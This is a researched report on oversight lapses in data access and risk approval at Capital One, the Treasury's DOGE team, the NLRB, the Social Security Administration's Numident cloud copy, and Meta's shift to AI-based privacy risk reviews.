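The Federal Reserve (2020), which supervises the bank's parent company, issued its own order at the same time. Banking Dive reported that the order imposed no fine but gave the parent's board 90 days to submit a plan for better risk management and internal controls. Bloomberg Law's *Capital One to Pay $80 Million Penalty Over Hack in OCC Accord* reported that Capital One said it had invested significant additional resources in its defenses since the breach and had made substantial progress on the orders' requirements.

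A jury convicted Thompson of wire fraud and computer crimes in June 2022 and acquitted her of identity theft and access device fraud. The judge sentenced her to the roughly 100 days she had already served and five years of probation. In March 2025 the Ninth Circuit threw out that sentence as unreasonably light. It rejected her suggestion that her crimes had done good by prompting companies to improve security, because she could have reported the flaws without stealing anything. The trial judge later reimposed time served, with five years of supervised release and $40.7 million in restitution, according to CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker*.

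The OCC lifted its repair order in 2022 (Visbanking, *OCC Ends 2020 Capital One Consent Order*), while Thompson was awaiting her first sentencing. The Federal Reserve's order lasted until July 5, 2023 (Federal Reserve, 2023). In its annual report the following February, Capital One (2024) said that the board's risk committee regularly receives reports on cyber threats and incidents, and that directors review the security program with its managers at least once a year. These arrangements give directors the information they need to press management for repairs, but in 2020 the OCC complained that directors had received some warnings and had not acted effectively on them.

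## The US Treasury's payment systems and the DOGE team

The US Treasury gave members of its DOGE team access to the systems that pay the government's bills. Most of the lapses that auditors later documented there happened in just over two weeks in early 2025, whereas Capital One left weak controls uncorrected for about four years.

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service runs the department's payment systems. In fiscal year 2025 it made nearly 1.3 billion payments, totaling over $6 trillion, for more than 250 federal entities, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service’s Sensitive Payment Systems’ Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026). These made up more than 88 percent of all federal payments that year.

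An agency that wants to pay someone usually starts in the Secure Payment System. One official enters a batch of payments and a different official must certify it, which makes it hard for either to send a false payment alone. Another system, the Payment Automation Manager, checks the batch before the bureau sends it to the Federal Reserve, and the Central Accounting Reporting System then collects the data for the government's accounts. Requiring two officials offers less protection against someone who can edit the underlying database, so permission to change data is far more dangerous than permission to read it.

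### DOGE's mandate and its Treasury team

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which was not a cabinet department, by executive order on January 20, 2025. He renamed a technology unit, the United States Digital Service, as the United States DOGE Service, and added a temporary organization inside it that ended on July 4, 2026. He told agency heads to set up their own DOGE teams and to give the DOGE Service "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, software and IT systems. The stated aim was to modernize federal technology and make government more efficient. Later orders gave the agency teams work on staffing, deregulation, contracts and grants. Teams went into many agencies, including the Social Security Administration, where the main dispute concerns a copy of the agency's database.

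Under the principle of least privilege, people get only the access their task requires, but Trump's order covered every unclassified system. DOGE associates later testified that pushing for high-level access was "operating procedure", according to Government Executive's *Treasury missed security controls in giving DOGE system access, GAO finds* (2026). The article also cites reports that Elon Musk's team wanted the Treasury to halt foreign aid payments and pressed officials to give Tom Krause, a DOGE employee, access to the systems for that purpose. One senior official refused and later lost his job.

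The Treasury approved narrower purposes. Its DOGE team was to study and improve the payment process, and to flag foreign aid payments for the State Department to review. In its April 2026 audit, GAO describes two team members with access to payment systems, whom it calls employee A and employee B.

Employee A had no account on those systems but could ask bureau staff to open any of them and show particular data. This "over the shoulder" access, which left no user log, kept employee A from changing records directly. Employee B had an account. GAO does not name this person, but Government Executive matched the details to Marko Elez, who resigned on February 6, 2025, after reports about racist posts on social media. GAO lists what employee B could reach:

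| System | Purpose | Employee B's access |
|--|--|--|
| Automated Standard Application for Payments | Lets recipients withdraw funds such as grants | Source code from January 28, but no data |
| Secure Payment System | Agencies create and certify payments | Personal data and source code from January 31; power to change or delete data until February 1 |
| Payment Automation Manager | Checks and groups payments | Personal data and source code from January 31 |
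| Central Accounting Reporting System | Produces payment reports | Data without personal information from February 3 |

The bureau removed this access on the day employee B resigned. Two days later a federal court barred the DOGE team from Treasury payment systems, and on April 11 the court allowed access again under conditions. GAO's findings cover events only up to that date, and GAO plans a second report on what followed.

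### The audit, control by control

GAO selected 14 controls from NIST's catalog and checked how the bureau had applied them to employee B, the only team member with a direct account.

| Area | Controls | Fully implemented | The rest |
|--|--|--|--|
| System access | 5 | 0 | 4 partial, 1 not implemented |
| System integrity | 2 | 1 | 1 not applicable |
| Confidentiality | 4 | 2 | 2 partial |
| Monitoring | 3 | 2 | 1 partial |

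One control, on changes to systems, did not apply because the DOGE team made no changes. The bureau fully met five of the 13 controls that did apply. It did not fully meet any of the five controls on system access.

The first access control is screening. The Treasury had classed employee B's position as "special-sensitive", meaning its holder could do "inestimable damage" to national security. It checked fingerprints, reviewed a security questionnaire and granted an interim secret clearance on January 22, the day after the appointment. The full background investigation was still to come. Bureau policy did not specify how much of the screening had to be complete before someone could see all federal payment data, so GAO could not tell whether employee B's screening was sufficient.

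Employee B also left without taking the required security training. Bureau officials replied that staff have 60 days to complete it and that employee B left before the deadline. They said they had briefed the employee on protecting information beforehand, but they could document only that a meeting took place, not what it covered. Employee B could read sensitive payment records within two weeks of joining, so a 60-day allowance that may be reasonable for someone with an ordinary office laptop was riskier here.

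The bureau gave Employee B, a member of the team, access without signed rules of behavior because the employee had a laptop. When officials learned of the mistake, they asked the employee to sign, but the employee resigned the same day.

The mistaken write access came from an inconsistent request. The requested access level for the Secure Payment System changed between "read-only" and "read/write" several times in the ticket's comments, and the last entry before approval specified "read/write". The administrator granted that level on January 31. Bureau officials said this was an accident and corrected it the next day. Until then, the account could alter payment amounts, but employee B could not have used it because the bureau did not provide login credentials until February 5, when staff walked the employee through the system.

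When employee B left, the bureau cut off access promptly but did not hold an exit interview or get the employee's signature acknowledging continuing duties to protect data. Bureau officials thought the interview was the Treasury's job because the Treasury employed the person. The Treasury agreed but had not held one. Policy calls for sending unsigned exit papers by overnight mail, but neither office tried to do so.

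The technical protections, which did not depend on anyone remembering a form or reading a ticket correctly, worked better. Employee B's laptop blocked unauthorized software, its hard drive was encrypted, and the bureau kept logs and reviewed them for suspicious activity. When employee B plugged in a USB storage device, the laptop blocked access to it. GAO could not establish why the employee had connected the device, but connecting it did not break the rules.

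### The email to another agency

The one confirmed breach of the rules by a DOGE team member involved a spreadsheet of payments by the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which listed the names of more than 350 people and the amounts paid to them. Employee A asked a bureau employee for the spreadsheet and then forwarded it to employee B. On January 30, employee B emailed it without the required approval to two DOGE team members at the General Services Administration, another federal agency. The email also contained the file's password, so GAO treated the file as unencrypted.

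The bureau had software for catching such messages, but had set it mainly to look for personal data going to recipients outside the federal government. Staff also reviewed daily reports of outgoing emails, but these had the same limitation. Officials explained that employees send a very large amount of payment information to other agencies every day. The bureau found the email only when it examined employee B's laptop after the resignation, and the Treasury disclosed it in court in March 2025.

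Bureau officials rated the disclosure "low risk" because the file had no Social Security numbers, addresses or birth dates. They said they had discussed the matter with the privacy office, but the conversation took place by phone and the office's director has since retired, so they could not document whether the privacy officer agreed.

GAO concluded that employee B broke the rules because the bureau had not implemented all the controls needed to ensure compliance. That conclusion may be too strong, since employee B never answered GAO's requests for contact and nobody has established whether training or a signature would have prevented the violation. Software that blocked the message would have prevented it. Tighter permissions on the payment systems would not have helped, because employee B sent the spreadsheet a day before receiving access to payment data. The spreadsheet came from a separate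 repository, through a colleague who had no account on the payment systems.

### The inspector general's friendlier verdict

The Treasury's inspector general, the department's internal auditor, published a separate report in June 2026 and judged the bureau's controls "generally adequate". The auditors examined 20 people whose access the bureau had granted or removed between October 2024 and February 2025. The group covered the Secure Payment System, the Payment Automation Manager and a system for international payments. The auditors checked each person's records for signed rules, completed training and approval by the right officials, among other things. The bureau had followed its procedures for 19 of the 20.

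Treasury Office of Inspector General auditors never mention DOGE, but the person they call only "a Treasury employee" matches GAO's employee B in all of the following details. The auditors say the employee received write access to the Secure Payment System by mistake on January 31, lost it on February 1 and first used the system in a guided walkthrough on February 5. They also describe missing rules of behavior and a spreadsheet of names and payments emailed to another agency.

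The two audits therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. The inspector general tested whether the bureau's process usually worked, and GAO tested whether it worked for the DOGE team. Of the 20 people in the inspector general's group, the bureau handled 19 properly and mishandled the only DOGE employee. Officials told the inspector general that this person "did not go through Fiscal Service’s normal onboarding process". That statement is the closest either audit comes to showing that special treatment led to the lapses. Neither audit establishes who decided to skip the usual process or whether haste was the reason.

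The comparison is limited because the group of 20 people is small and the auditors do not describe it as a random sample. They also tested fewer controls than GAO did, so the other 19 might not have passed all of GAO's tests.

The auditors disagreed about the write access granted by mistake. The inspector general attributed it to human error and did not count it as a finding, because the bureau corrected the access before anyone used it. GAO counted it as a weakness because the bureau had no step for comparing the access granted with the access approved. GAO's view is more persuasive, because another administrator could easily make the same mistake of granting the last access level written on a ticket.

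Neither audit found that anyone on the DOGE team had altered payment data. GAO reached that conclusion from system logs. The inspector general found that employee B had not used the write access, and found no evidence of fraud in the payments it examined.

### Older weaknesses and new ones

Several of the gaps GAO found extended beyond the DOGE team. The bureau's email software would have missed the same spreadsheet from any employee, and bureau policies let other new users open payment systems before finishing training. The inspector general also found that the email policy was unclear about when names and similar details needed encryption and approval, so even a careful employee could have misread it.

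The inspector general found older problems in the payments themselves:

- Since the international payment system began in 2004, the bureau had never checked its payments against the federal database of people who owe the government money.
- Over two months, more than 560,000 domestic payments worth about $23 billion carried plainly invalid taxpayer numbers, such as one digit repeated nine times. Nearly all came from the Internal Revenue Service, and the auditors could not tell how many were improper.
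- Bureau staff had validated 31 of 66 forms appointing payment officials even though the forms were incomplete.

The payment process that DOGE said it wanted to improve therefore had real problems. But the inspector general's auditors found them without needing the power to change records. They reviewed samples and asked bureau staff to run database queries.

The DOGE team's arrival exposed how much the bureau relied on people joining in the usual way. If a member of the bureau's own staff had a laptop, that was normally good evidence that they had signed the rules. Employee B worked for the Treasury, arrived under a temporary hiring authority for a new administration, and used the bureau's systems without going through its onboarding, so each office could assume that the other had done the paperwork. A slower start would have given officials more time to notice the missing signature, but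 requiring a recorded signature before issuing any login would have prevented the problem even with a fast start.

### The Treasury's response

The bureau agreed with three of GAO's six recommendations: to require training before access, to check that the access granted matches the access approved, and to tighten its controls on outgoing email. Treasury lawyers had told GAO that it would be infeasible to review every unencrypted email containing payment data sent to other agencies. The bureau instead promised additional software controls.

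The bureau neither accepted nor rejected the other three recommendations. It replied that the Treasury's security manual already sets minimum screening requirements. GAO answered that the manual sets them for jobs, not for access to particular systems. On signed rules and exit interviews, the bureau pointed out that employee B was not its employee and that its own staff already follow such procedures. GAO replied that the bureau's exit procedures do not distinguish between its own employees and people from elsewhere in the department.

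The bureau was more accommodating two months later, when it agreed with the aims of all nine of the inspector general's recommendations. It promised to state explicitly that the rules of behavior apply to every user, regardless of employer, which would close the gap that employee B passed through. The inspector general had not verified the fixes that the bureau reported as complete. According to GAO's *DOGE* (2026), the bureau had not implemented GAO's recommendations by September 2026.

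### Six agencies and missing records

That September report covers DOGE teams at six other agencies, and GAO could not complete the kind of assessment it had made at the Treasury. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Education Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that their teams had access to more than 23 systems in total, but did not supply enough information for GAO to tell what team members could see or change. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer the questions about access.

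Only the CFPB, Education and the SEC provided any documents about safeguards. GAO's *DOGE* gives examples of how incomplete these were. Education produced signed rules of behavior for five of its six team members but did not respond to repeated requests for the sixth. The SEC showed that one team member had undergone a background investigation in 2017 but would not confirm that the result was favorable.

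Bracken (2026) reports in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* that the agencies gave several reasons for withholding information. NOAA's general counsel argued that GAO lacked authority to conduct an audit requested by a committee's ranking member, its senior minority-party lawmaker. The CFPB, Education and the SEC cited lawsuits or the nature of the information, and the CFPB also said the request was unduly burdensome. GAO replied that the law entitles it to the records, that it has routinely obtained similar ones from these agencies, and that it keeps them as confidential as the agencies must.

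The dispute extends beyond these six. GAO's general counsel told staff of "some outright denials" from agencies, according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog*. She later said, though, that GAO was working through its access problems. In a separate review, GAO identified 206 DOGE personnel in the Executive Office of the President but did not receive the training records it requested for them.

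When records are missing, Congress cannot determine whether a DOGE team misused data or whether an agency lacked safeguards. The Treasury appears to have done much worse than the agencies that refused to answer, partly because it let auditors examine its tickets, logs and laptop analysis.

### The labor board

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) investigates complaints of unfair treatment by employers and unions. Daniel Berulis, a security architect at the board, sent Congress a disclosure about DOGE on April 14, 2025. He alleged that DOGE officials met the board's leaders on March 3 and demanded powerful accounts exempt from logging, according to Krebs on Security (2025). He also alleged that DOGE accounts downloaded more than 10 gigabytes from the board's case files, which include information about employees who want to form unions. Berulis told NPR (2025) that he could not attest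 to the team's goal or what it was doing with the data.

Krebs on Security also reported that code Elez had published that January closely resembled one program that, according to Berulis, a DOGE account had downloaded. Elez had adapted his code from a public program with the same description, so the resemblance does not show that he was at the board.

GAO's audit of the NLRB covered a later period. Two General Services Administration employees joined the board as its DOGE team on April 16, under agreements that expired on July 25. They asked for access to seven human resources systems, and the board arranged access to two. But they never collected their laptops, and GAO found no sign-ins to their network accounts.

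GAO did not examine events before April 16, to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the board's inspector general. Its finding therefore neither supports nor refutes Berulis's allegations about March. Whistleblower Aid, which represents him, made the same point to Government Executive. Board officials told GAO that the DOGE Service first contacted them on April 15, which conflicts with his account of a meeting six weeks earlier.

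The board deleted the two employees' accounts on individual systems in August 2025, before GAO asked to see them, so GAO could not verify what those accounts had permission to do. The board kept their main network accounts, through which the two would have had to sign in. A WIRED article, excerpted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026), presented the deletion as eliminating the records of what DOGE members had accessed, which overstates the loss for the period GAO studied. The inspector general's investigation of the earlier period was still open in July 2026.

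## The copy of the Social Security database

GAO could check what Treasury officials said against tickets, logs and a laptop, but the most detailed account of events at the Social Security Administration (SSA) comes from a whistleblower. Charles Borges, SSA's chief data officer, alleged in August 2025 that officials linked to DOGE had put a live copy of the agency's master file of Social Security numbers in a cloud environment that they ran themselves.

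His lawyers set out the allegation in Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025). They sent it to four congressional committees and the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that receives whistleblowers' disclosures. The file is the Numerical Identification System, or Numident. It holds what people supply when they apply for a Social Security card, including their name, birth date, citizenship and address, and their parents' names and Social Security numbers. The Social Security Administration has issued more than 450 million numbers.

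Borges could not see inside the cloud environment, so he based his account on colleagues' reports and on internal emails and forms, which his lawyers quote. Those quotations are stronger evidence than his legal conclusions, such as the claim that officials may have violated federal privacy and computer crime laws.

### Five weeks from request to authorization

Two unions and a retirees' group had sued the agency in February 2025 to keep DOGE from accessing personal data. A federal judge barred the team's access on March 20, and the Supreme Court suspended the ban on June 6. Four days later John Solly, who had joined the chief information officer's staff in March, asked technical staff for a cloud environment that could receive Numident data. The stated purpose was to improve how the agency exchanges data. Borges did not consider such a project dangerous if it had proper security controls.

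The request changed twice the next day, first to moving the Numident into a test environment and then to full administrative access to that environment. Developers usually test software on sanitized records because test environments have weaker protections. An administrator can also change those protections.

On June 12 a career official sent a "Risk Acceptance Request Form" to a career executive and to Aram Moghaddassi, who had worked for Elon Musk's companies Neuralink and X before joining the agency as a DOGE engineer. He became chief information officer that month, and policy required the holder of that post to sign for a risk this high. The official scored the request at 15, which the form classed as "very high", and gave four reasons:

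- The environment had no authorization to operate, so nobody had confirmed that it had the right controls.
- The developers planned to import the Numident and could import any other live data from the agency's network. Unauthorized access to the Numident would have a "catastrophic impact to SSA beneficiaries and SSA programs".
- As administrators, the developers could open parts of the environment to the public.
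- They could also start Amazon cloud services that the government had not approved.

Agency policy reserved administrative control for the Division of Infrastructure Services. The official recommended that the project use no live data, work with that division and obtain an authorization to operate.

HSGAC Minority Staff, who work for the Democrats on the Senate's homeland security committee, reported that the assessment put the likelihood of a breach with "catastrophic adverse effect" at 35 to 65 percent. Organizations often score a risk by multiplying a likelihood from one to five by an impact from one to five. On that scale, a score of 15 would combine the middle likelihood with the worst impact. The percentage is therefore probably a broad band that an official chose by judgment rather than a measured probability, but it still means that someone whose job was to assess such requests thought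 a catastrophe was about as likely as not.

Career staff then pointed out that the form covered two decisions, one about administrative access and one about the data. On June 23 officials approved the access but held back the data "until we have a clear understanding" of how to monitor it and which security controls would apply. Borges also heard that the agency's information security office had decided that live Numident data could not go into a test cloud.

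The data request went instead to Michael Russo, a senior adviser who had been chief information officer until late March. Staff told him on June 25 that the project would copy "live data rather than the usual sanitized data", and he replied "Approved".

On July 15, 20 days after Russo's approval, Moghaddassi signed a provisional authorization to operate, apparently for the same environment. He wrote that "the business need is higher than the security risk" and that he accepted all the risks. The disclosure doesn't date the transfer, but by late June Borges was hearing that people were running code against live data in that environment. If those reports were right, the copy was in use for weeks before anyone authorized the system that held it.

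### Who accepted the risk and who would bear the loss

Borges links three of the four people who handled the request to DOGE, although their duties were formally separate. Solly made the request, Russo approved the transfer and Moghaddassi accepted the risk. The fourth, a career official, assessed the request. *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* (Hager, 2025) reported that key DOGE team members had moved into permanent jobs at the agency, including its top technology posts. In those posts, they could approve their colleagues' requests without breaking any rule about who signs.

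Moghaddassi may also have been judging his own project. An employee in his office told Borges on August 11 that Moghaddassi owned two cloud accounts that the infrastructure division did not manage and that had access to both test and live data. The employee did not explicitly say that these accounts held the copy. If they did, Moghaddassi was weighing the risk against his own business need. NIST's guide bars a system's owner from authorizing it, though owning a cloud account does not necessarily make someone the system's owner in NIST's sense.

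The career staff identified the danger, proposed safer terms and split a bundled request so that the riskier half would get its own decision, but they lacked the power to refuse it. When the security office reportedly objected, the request moved to an official who approved it.

Moghaddassi's sentence has the form of a cost-benefit comparison, which an authorizing official is supposed to make, but it leaves out the relevant alternative. He could have refused the use of live data without ending the project, because his staff had described a version without it that the infrastructure division would help to run. He needed to decide whether using live data, under the developers' own control, added enough benefit to justify the extra risk. The sentence does not address that question or estimate the need. The authorization may have contained a fuller argument or conditions that Borges's lawyers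 did not quote.

He could accept responsibility for the risks, but other people would bear the losses. If criminals obtained the file, the people listed in it would face identity theft and might lose benefits, and taxpayers would pay to repair the damage. Borges told his superiors on August 6 that in the worst case everyone might need a new Social Security number, and one of them acknowledged the possibility.

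Every federal authorizing official accepts risks on behalf of other people, so this alone does not make the decision improper. But the official's independence matters more when the people who would be harmed have no say. Recording the decision to accept a risk is also better than bypassing the safeguard without a record, because without the signed form, Borges would have had much less to show Congress.

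### The disputed monitoring

Borges alleged that the environment had no verified audit or oversight mechanism. Nobody outside the former DOGE group could see what code its members were running on the data, and nobody independent was tracking who opened the data or how they used it. His job required full visibility into systems holding live data, but he had no visibility into this one.

Mike Crapo, the Republican chairman of the Senate Finance Committee (2025), asked the agency to respond. Commissioner Bisignano (2025) replied on September 16 that the acting chief information security officer had determined the allegation was "unfounded". He described the location as a secured server in the agency's cloud that had long held Numident data and that staff continuously monitored. He added that the agency had detected no unauthorized access to the file, that the cloud environment is audited every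 year, and that the agency had stored personal data with Amazon since late 2015 or early 2016.

Both accounts could be partly true. Monitoring the agency's whole cloud would not necessarily reveal what an administrator did inside one account. Bisignano also denied that the agency had moved the Numident to a "private cloud", while the risk form concerned a "Virtual Private Cloud". A private cloud usually means computers reserved for one organization, and a virtual private cloud is an isolated part of a shared cloud such as Amazon's. His denial could therefore be literally correct without contradicting Borges.

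Other parts of the reply are harder to reconcile with the documents. Crapo had asked how the agency assessed the risk of letting certain employees move Numident data. Bisignano described employee vetting and access rules, and wrote that the process "did not diverge from standard agency processes". He did not mention the risk form, which described a departure from agency policy, or the approvals by Russo and Moghaddassi.

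It is also unclear how independent the agency's review was. The reviewers included the agency's chief information officers, and Moghaddassi was the official who had accepted the risk. Borges's lawyers said the security officer's staff worked within the chief information officer's organization, although Bisignano later wrote that the agency had begun moving cybersecurity under a separate chief in June.

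FedScoop also reported that Bisignano criticized Borges for not taking his concerns to colleagues in security, data and infrastructure before August 6. Borges contacted the security and infrastructure offices over the following days, and some staff sent him documents. He never heard back from Solly or another DOGE-linked employee, Edward Coristine, and he learned that the agency's lawyers had advised employees not to answer his questions.

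Borges, whose job was to ask where the agency's data had gone, resigned before the end of August. According to the Washington Examiner's *SSA tells Senate data remains secure after whistleblower allegations tied to DOGE* (2025), he said that leaders had ignored his warnings and that this had contributed to a hostile work environment.

### The government's admissions about March 2025

On January 16, 2026, Justice Department lawyers filed a "Notice of Corrections to the Record" in the unions' lawsuit, correcting sworn statements that agency officials had made in March 2025. A lawyer for the plaintiffs forwarded the notice to the appeals court (Swift, 2026). The Justice Department lawyers were relaying what the agency had told them, and the corrections are admissions against the agency's interest.

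| Date in 2025 | What the agency admitted | What it could not establish or did not find |
|--|--|--|
| March 3 | A DOGE team member emailed an encrypted file to the Department of Homeland Security and copied in two DOGE associates outside the agency. The file probably held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people. | The exact contents, and whether the two associates had the password |
| March 7 to 17 | Team members shared data through Cloudflare, an outside service that the agency had not approved for its data. | Which data, and whether Cloudflare's server still holds it |
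| March 24 | A team member searched personal data in the Numident four days after the court's ban. Access ended around noon. | The notice gives no purpose for the searches |
| March 24 | A team member sent a signed "Voter Data Agreement" to a political group that wanted to overturn election results in certain states. | Evidence that anyone gave the group agency data |
| March 26 to April 2 | A team member had access to ten sets of tables containing personal data. | Any use of that access |
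| April 9 to June 11 | A team member had access to a call center profile that could show personal data. | Whether the person viewed any |

These events are separate from the cloud copy. In March, team members used Cloudflare, an outside company's service. Borges described an environment that staff set up in June inside the agency's own Amazon cloud, and the notice does not mention that environment. *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?*, a newsletter from American Oversight, a group that sues for government records, is therefore wrong to suggest that the notice confirmed his allegation about the copy.

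The notice does lend some support to another of Borges's claims, that on the evening of March 21, a day after the ban, officials told staff to restore access for two DOGE employees. He counted 42 access profiles, some with broader permissions than before, and said that on March 24 the security office revoked those that lacked proper requests. Garcia (2026), the senior Democrat on the House oversight committee, cited this allegation in a letter to Bisignano about the corrections. The agency has admitted that one person could still search the Numident on the morning of March 24, but not that anyone ordered staff to undo the ban.

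The admissions also weaken the agency's argument that it had detected no misuse. In March 2025 Russo told the court under oath that the agency continuously monitored its network and had safeguards against outside servers. Team members were using Cloudflare at the time, and the agency learned this only from a review of records it obtained in October or later. If its monitoring missed ten days of sharing through an outside service, it might also miss activity by administrators inside an approved cloud.

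On January 6, ten days before the notice, Bisignano assured senators that nobody had accessed or shared Numident data "in any unauthorized manner", according to Democratic senators Whitehouse and Wyden (2026). The agency had already told the Justice Department of its concerns on December 10. Bisignano may have meant that the employee who searched the Numident still had a working account, but a judge had barred that access.

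### The agency's repairs

Crapo wrote again after the notice, and Bisignano (2026) replied in February. He said that specialists had searched electronic records, read a year of emails by the temporary appointees known as special government employees, and copied the devices of the people involved for forensic study. He said they found no evidence that anyone had shared data with the political group. The search was fairly thorough and supports this denial better than anything the agency had offered for its earlier ones, but it does not establish what went through Cloudflare.

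The agency had made two referrals to the Office of Special Counsel under the Hatch Act, which restricts federal employees' political activity. Bisignano disclosed that the person who signed the voter agreement had been acting chief information officer and had left in June 2025. An official in that role would normally help enforce the agency's data exchange procedures, but this agreement never went through them.

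He blamed the earlier leadership and pointed to his own changes. The agency had created the posts of chief risk officer and chief of security and resiliency, both reporting directly to him. It had also cut its open audit recommendations from 180 in May 2025 to 105, which he called a 30-year low.

A security chief who does not report to the chief information officer is an improvement, because that person can object to a technology project without opposing their own boss. But the cloud request, Russo's approval and Moghaddassi's authorization all came after Bisignano took office on May 7, 2025, and by his account the new structure began operating in June as officials took up their posts. He said the chief risk officer's duties cover fraud, improper payments and the quality of benefit decisions, but he did not say that either chief could veto a risk acceptance. The count of audit recommendations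 covers the whole agency, so it cannot show whether anyone corrected the cloud environment.

### The thumb drive, the courts and the investigators

On March 10, 2026, the Washington Post reported the most serious allegation, which came from a different whistleblower's complaint about a former DOGE software engineer. According to Whitehouse and Wyden's summary, the engineer allegedly copied at least one of two restricted databases to a personal thumb drive and planned to upload the data at a new job. American Oversight identifies the databases as the Numident and a file of death records, and says the engineer allegedly expected a presidential pardon if the actions proved illegal.

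Government lawyers told the court that the Post had not independently confirmed the accusations. The data also may not have come from the cloud copy, since DOGE team members had other ways to access the Numident. If the accusations are true, they show why the agency needed independent records of who copied what.

The courts have taken the disclosures seriously but have not decided whether the allegations are true. In April 2026 the full appeals court voted nine to six to cancel the ban on DOGE's access, because the groups that sued had not shown irreparable harm. The same majority called the January admissions "alarming" and the thumb-drive allegations "even more alarming", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Order* (2026). The majority left the parties free to introduce more evidence, and the trial judge, Ellen Hollander, allowed the groups to seek documents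 and testimony.

The Social Security Administration's *Motion to Rescind or Stay Court's April 14 Order as Improvidently Granted* (2026) argued that the case was moot because the agency no longer had a DOGE team, and that the lawsuit concerned the decision to grant access, not later misuse. The absence of a team matters less if its members now hold permanent posts. Hollander denied the motion on June 26 in *Order* (2026).

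In October another judge ruled that the Office of Personnel Management had unlawfully let DOGE see federal employees' records, as Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026) reported. That ruling concerned a different agency and other data, so it does not establish what happened to the Numident.

Congress has also asked for independent investigations. The Office of Rep. Larson (2025) said GAO was examining DOGE's access to confidential data, including at Social Security. Garcia (2025) asked the agency's inspector general for the risk form and for any requests to bypass normal procedures. Senator Gary Peters later urged the inspector general to address the allegations publicly. An auditor with access to the cloud accounts could resolve much of the dispute by checking who administered them, which logs existed and whether anyone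 exported the file.

Whitehouse and Wyden wrote in July 2026 that Bisignano had promised at his confirmation hearing to review the agency's databases but had never given them the findings. They asked again whether the agency had completed a forensic audit of every device, account and outside service that DOGE personnel used. In November, American Oversight sued for officials' emails about the Numident, the cloud environment and the risk assessments.

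## Meta's replacement of human risk reviewers with AI

At the Social Security Administration, people who wanted a project also held posts that let them approve it. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, rewrote its review procedure in 2025, giving product teams more power over their own approvals. It also began handing most of the human reviewers' decisions to an AI system.

The fullest account is NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, which is based on internal documents and interviews with current and former employees, several of them anonymous. The documents are good evidence of what Meta planned, but they don't show how well the system works.

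### Human review and the 2020 order

Under the old procedure, risk assessors had to approve a new feature before it could go out to billions of users. Privacy reviews covered how the feature would use people's data, and integrity reviews covered whether it could spread things like violent content or falsehoods. According to NPR, humans did almost all of this work.

According to Meta's *Privacy Progress Update*, experts from several departments reviewed each project for privacy and decided what had to change before launch. Disagreements went to product and policy leaders and ultimately to the chief executive. A later technical check confirmed that engineers had built the agreed protections. Meta reviewed about 1,400 products, features and data practices a month, and had already automated part of the work by reusing decisions from reviews of similar projects.

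The privacy reviews are a legal duty. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused the company of violating a 2012 privacy order. Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to pay $5 billion and accepted a stricter order without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires the company to:

- Review each new or modified product, service or practice before putting it into use. The review must assess the risks to users' information, the safeguards against them, and whether users get enough notice and, if necessary, a chance to consent.
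- Write a fuller report on anything that poses a material risk, such as a product for minors or one that uses health, financial or biometric data. The report must list known safeguards that the company decided against, with its reasons.
- Send the chief executive and an outside assessor a quarterly list of all privacy decisions.
- Test its safeguards at least once a year.

The order does not specify that a person must carry out the review, and it requires Meta to adjust its privacy program in light of "new or more efficient technological or operational methods". Using AI is therefore not a violation in itself, though a system that approved projects without actually assessing their risks would be hard to reconcile with the order. The order covers only users' information, so it does not require Meta to review whether a feature could spread violent content or falsehoods.

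### From questionnaire to launch

A slide that NPR obtained sets out the new process:

1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases the team receives an "instant decision" from the AI system, which identifies areas of risk and sets requirements for dealing with them.
3. The team verifies that it has met the requirements.
4. The team launches the product.

People still review some projects, including those that involve new risks and those where the team wants more feedback. But human review is no longer the default, and NPR reported that product teams decide whether to ask for it.

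Suppose a team wants Instagram to suggest friends who are nearby. It states on the questionnaire that the feature uses location data, and the system requires the team to get users' consent and delete the data promptly. The team builds in both requirements, confirms this and launches. Unless the system flags the risk, nobody outside the team has to consider whether a stalker could use the feature to find someone.

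Meta also changed who decides how much risk is acceptable. The Information had already reported, in *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams' Sway Over Product Releases*, on an internal post that reduced privacy teams' authority to delay launches. Product teams would have the final say on which privacy risks to accept and whether to release a product. This was a separate decision from automating the assessments, because Meta could have automated them and still let a privacy team block a launch. Executives told staff that the reviews had slowed launches, so the link between speed and a weaker safeguard is clearer here than at Uber or Capital One.

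### What the 90 percent measures

The documents said that Meta would soon automate "up to 90%" of risk assessments. In an internal post in March 2025, Michel Protti, then Meta's chief privacy officer for product, likewise wrote about automating reviews and giving product teams more say in 90 percent of cases. The figure is a planned share of reviews and does not measure how many reviewers would lose their jobs, how often the system is right, or how much of the total risk it handles.

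If AI handles 90 percent of reviews, its share of the risk could be far smaller. If most reviews concern small changes to existing features, people could examine the remaining tenth and still see nearly everything dangerous. But that depends on sorting the cases correctly, and one dangerous feature misclassified as routine among thousands would barely change the percentage.

Meta's plan for content moderation involves a similar number, which has caused some confusion. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on that plan in June 2026. Content reviewers judge what users post, whereas risk reviewers judge what Meta itself is about to release.

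### Meta's case and the insiders' objections

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still using human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It also said it audits the automated decisions on projects that people don't assess. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* reports that a spokesperson described the change to TechCrunch as part of a maturing program in which Meta had invested more than $8 billion.

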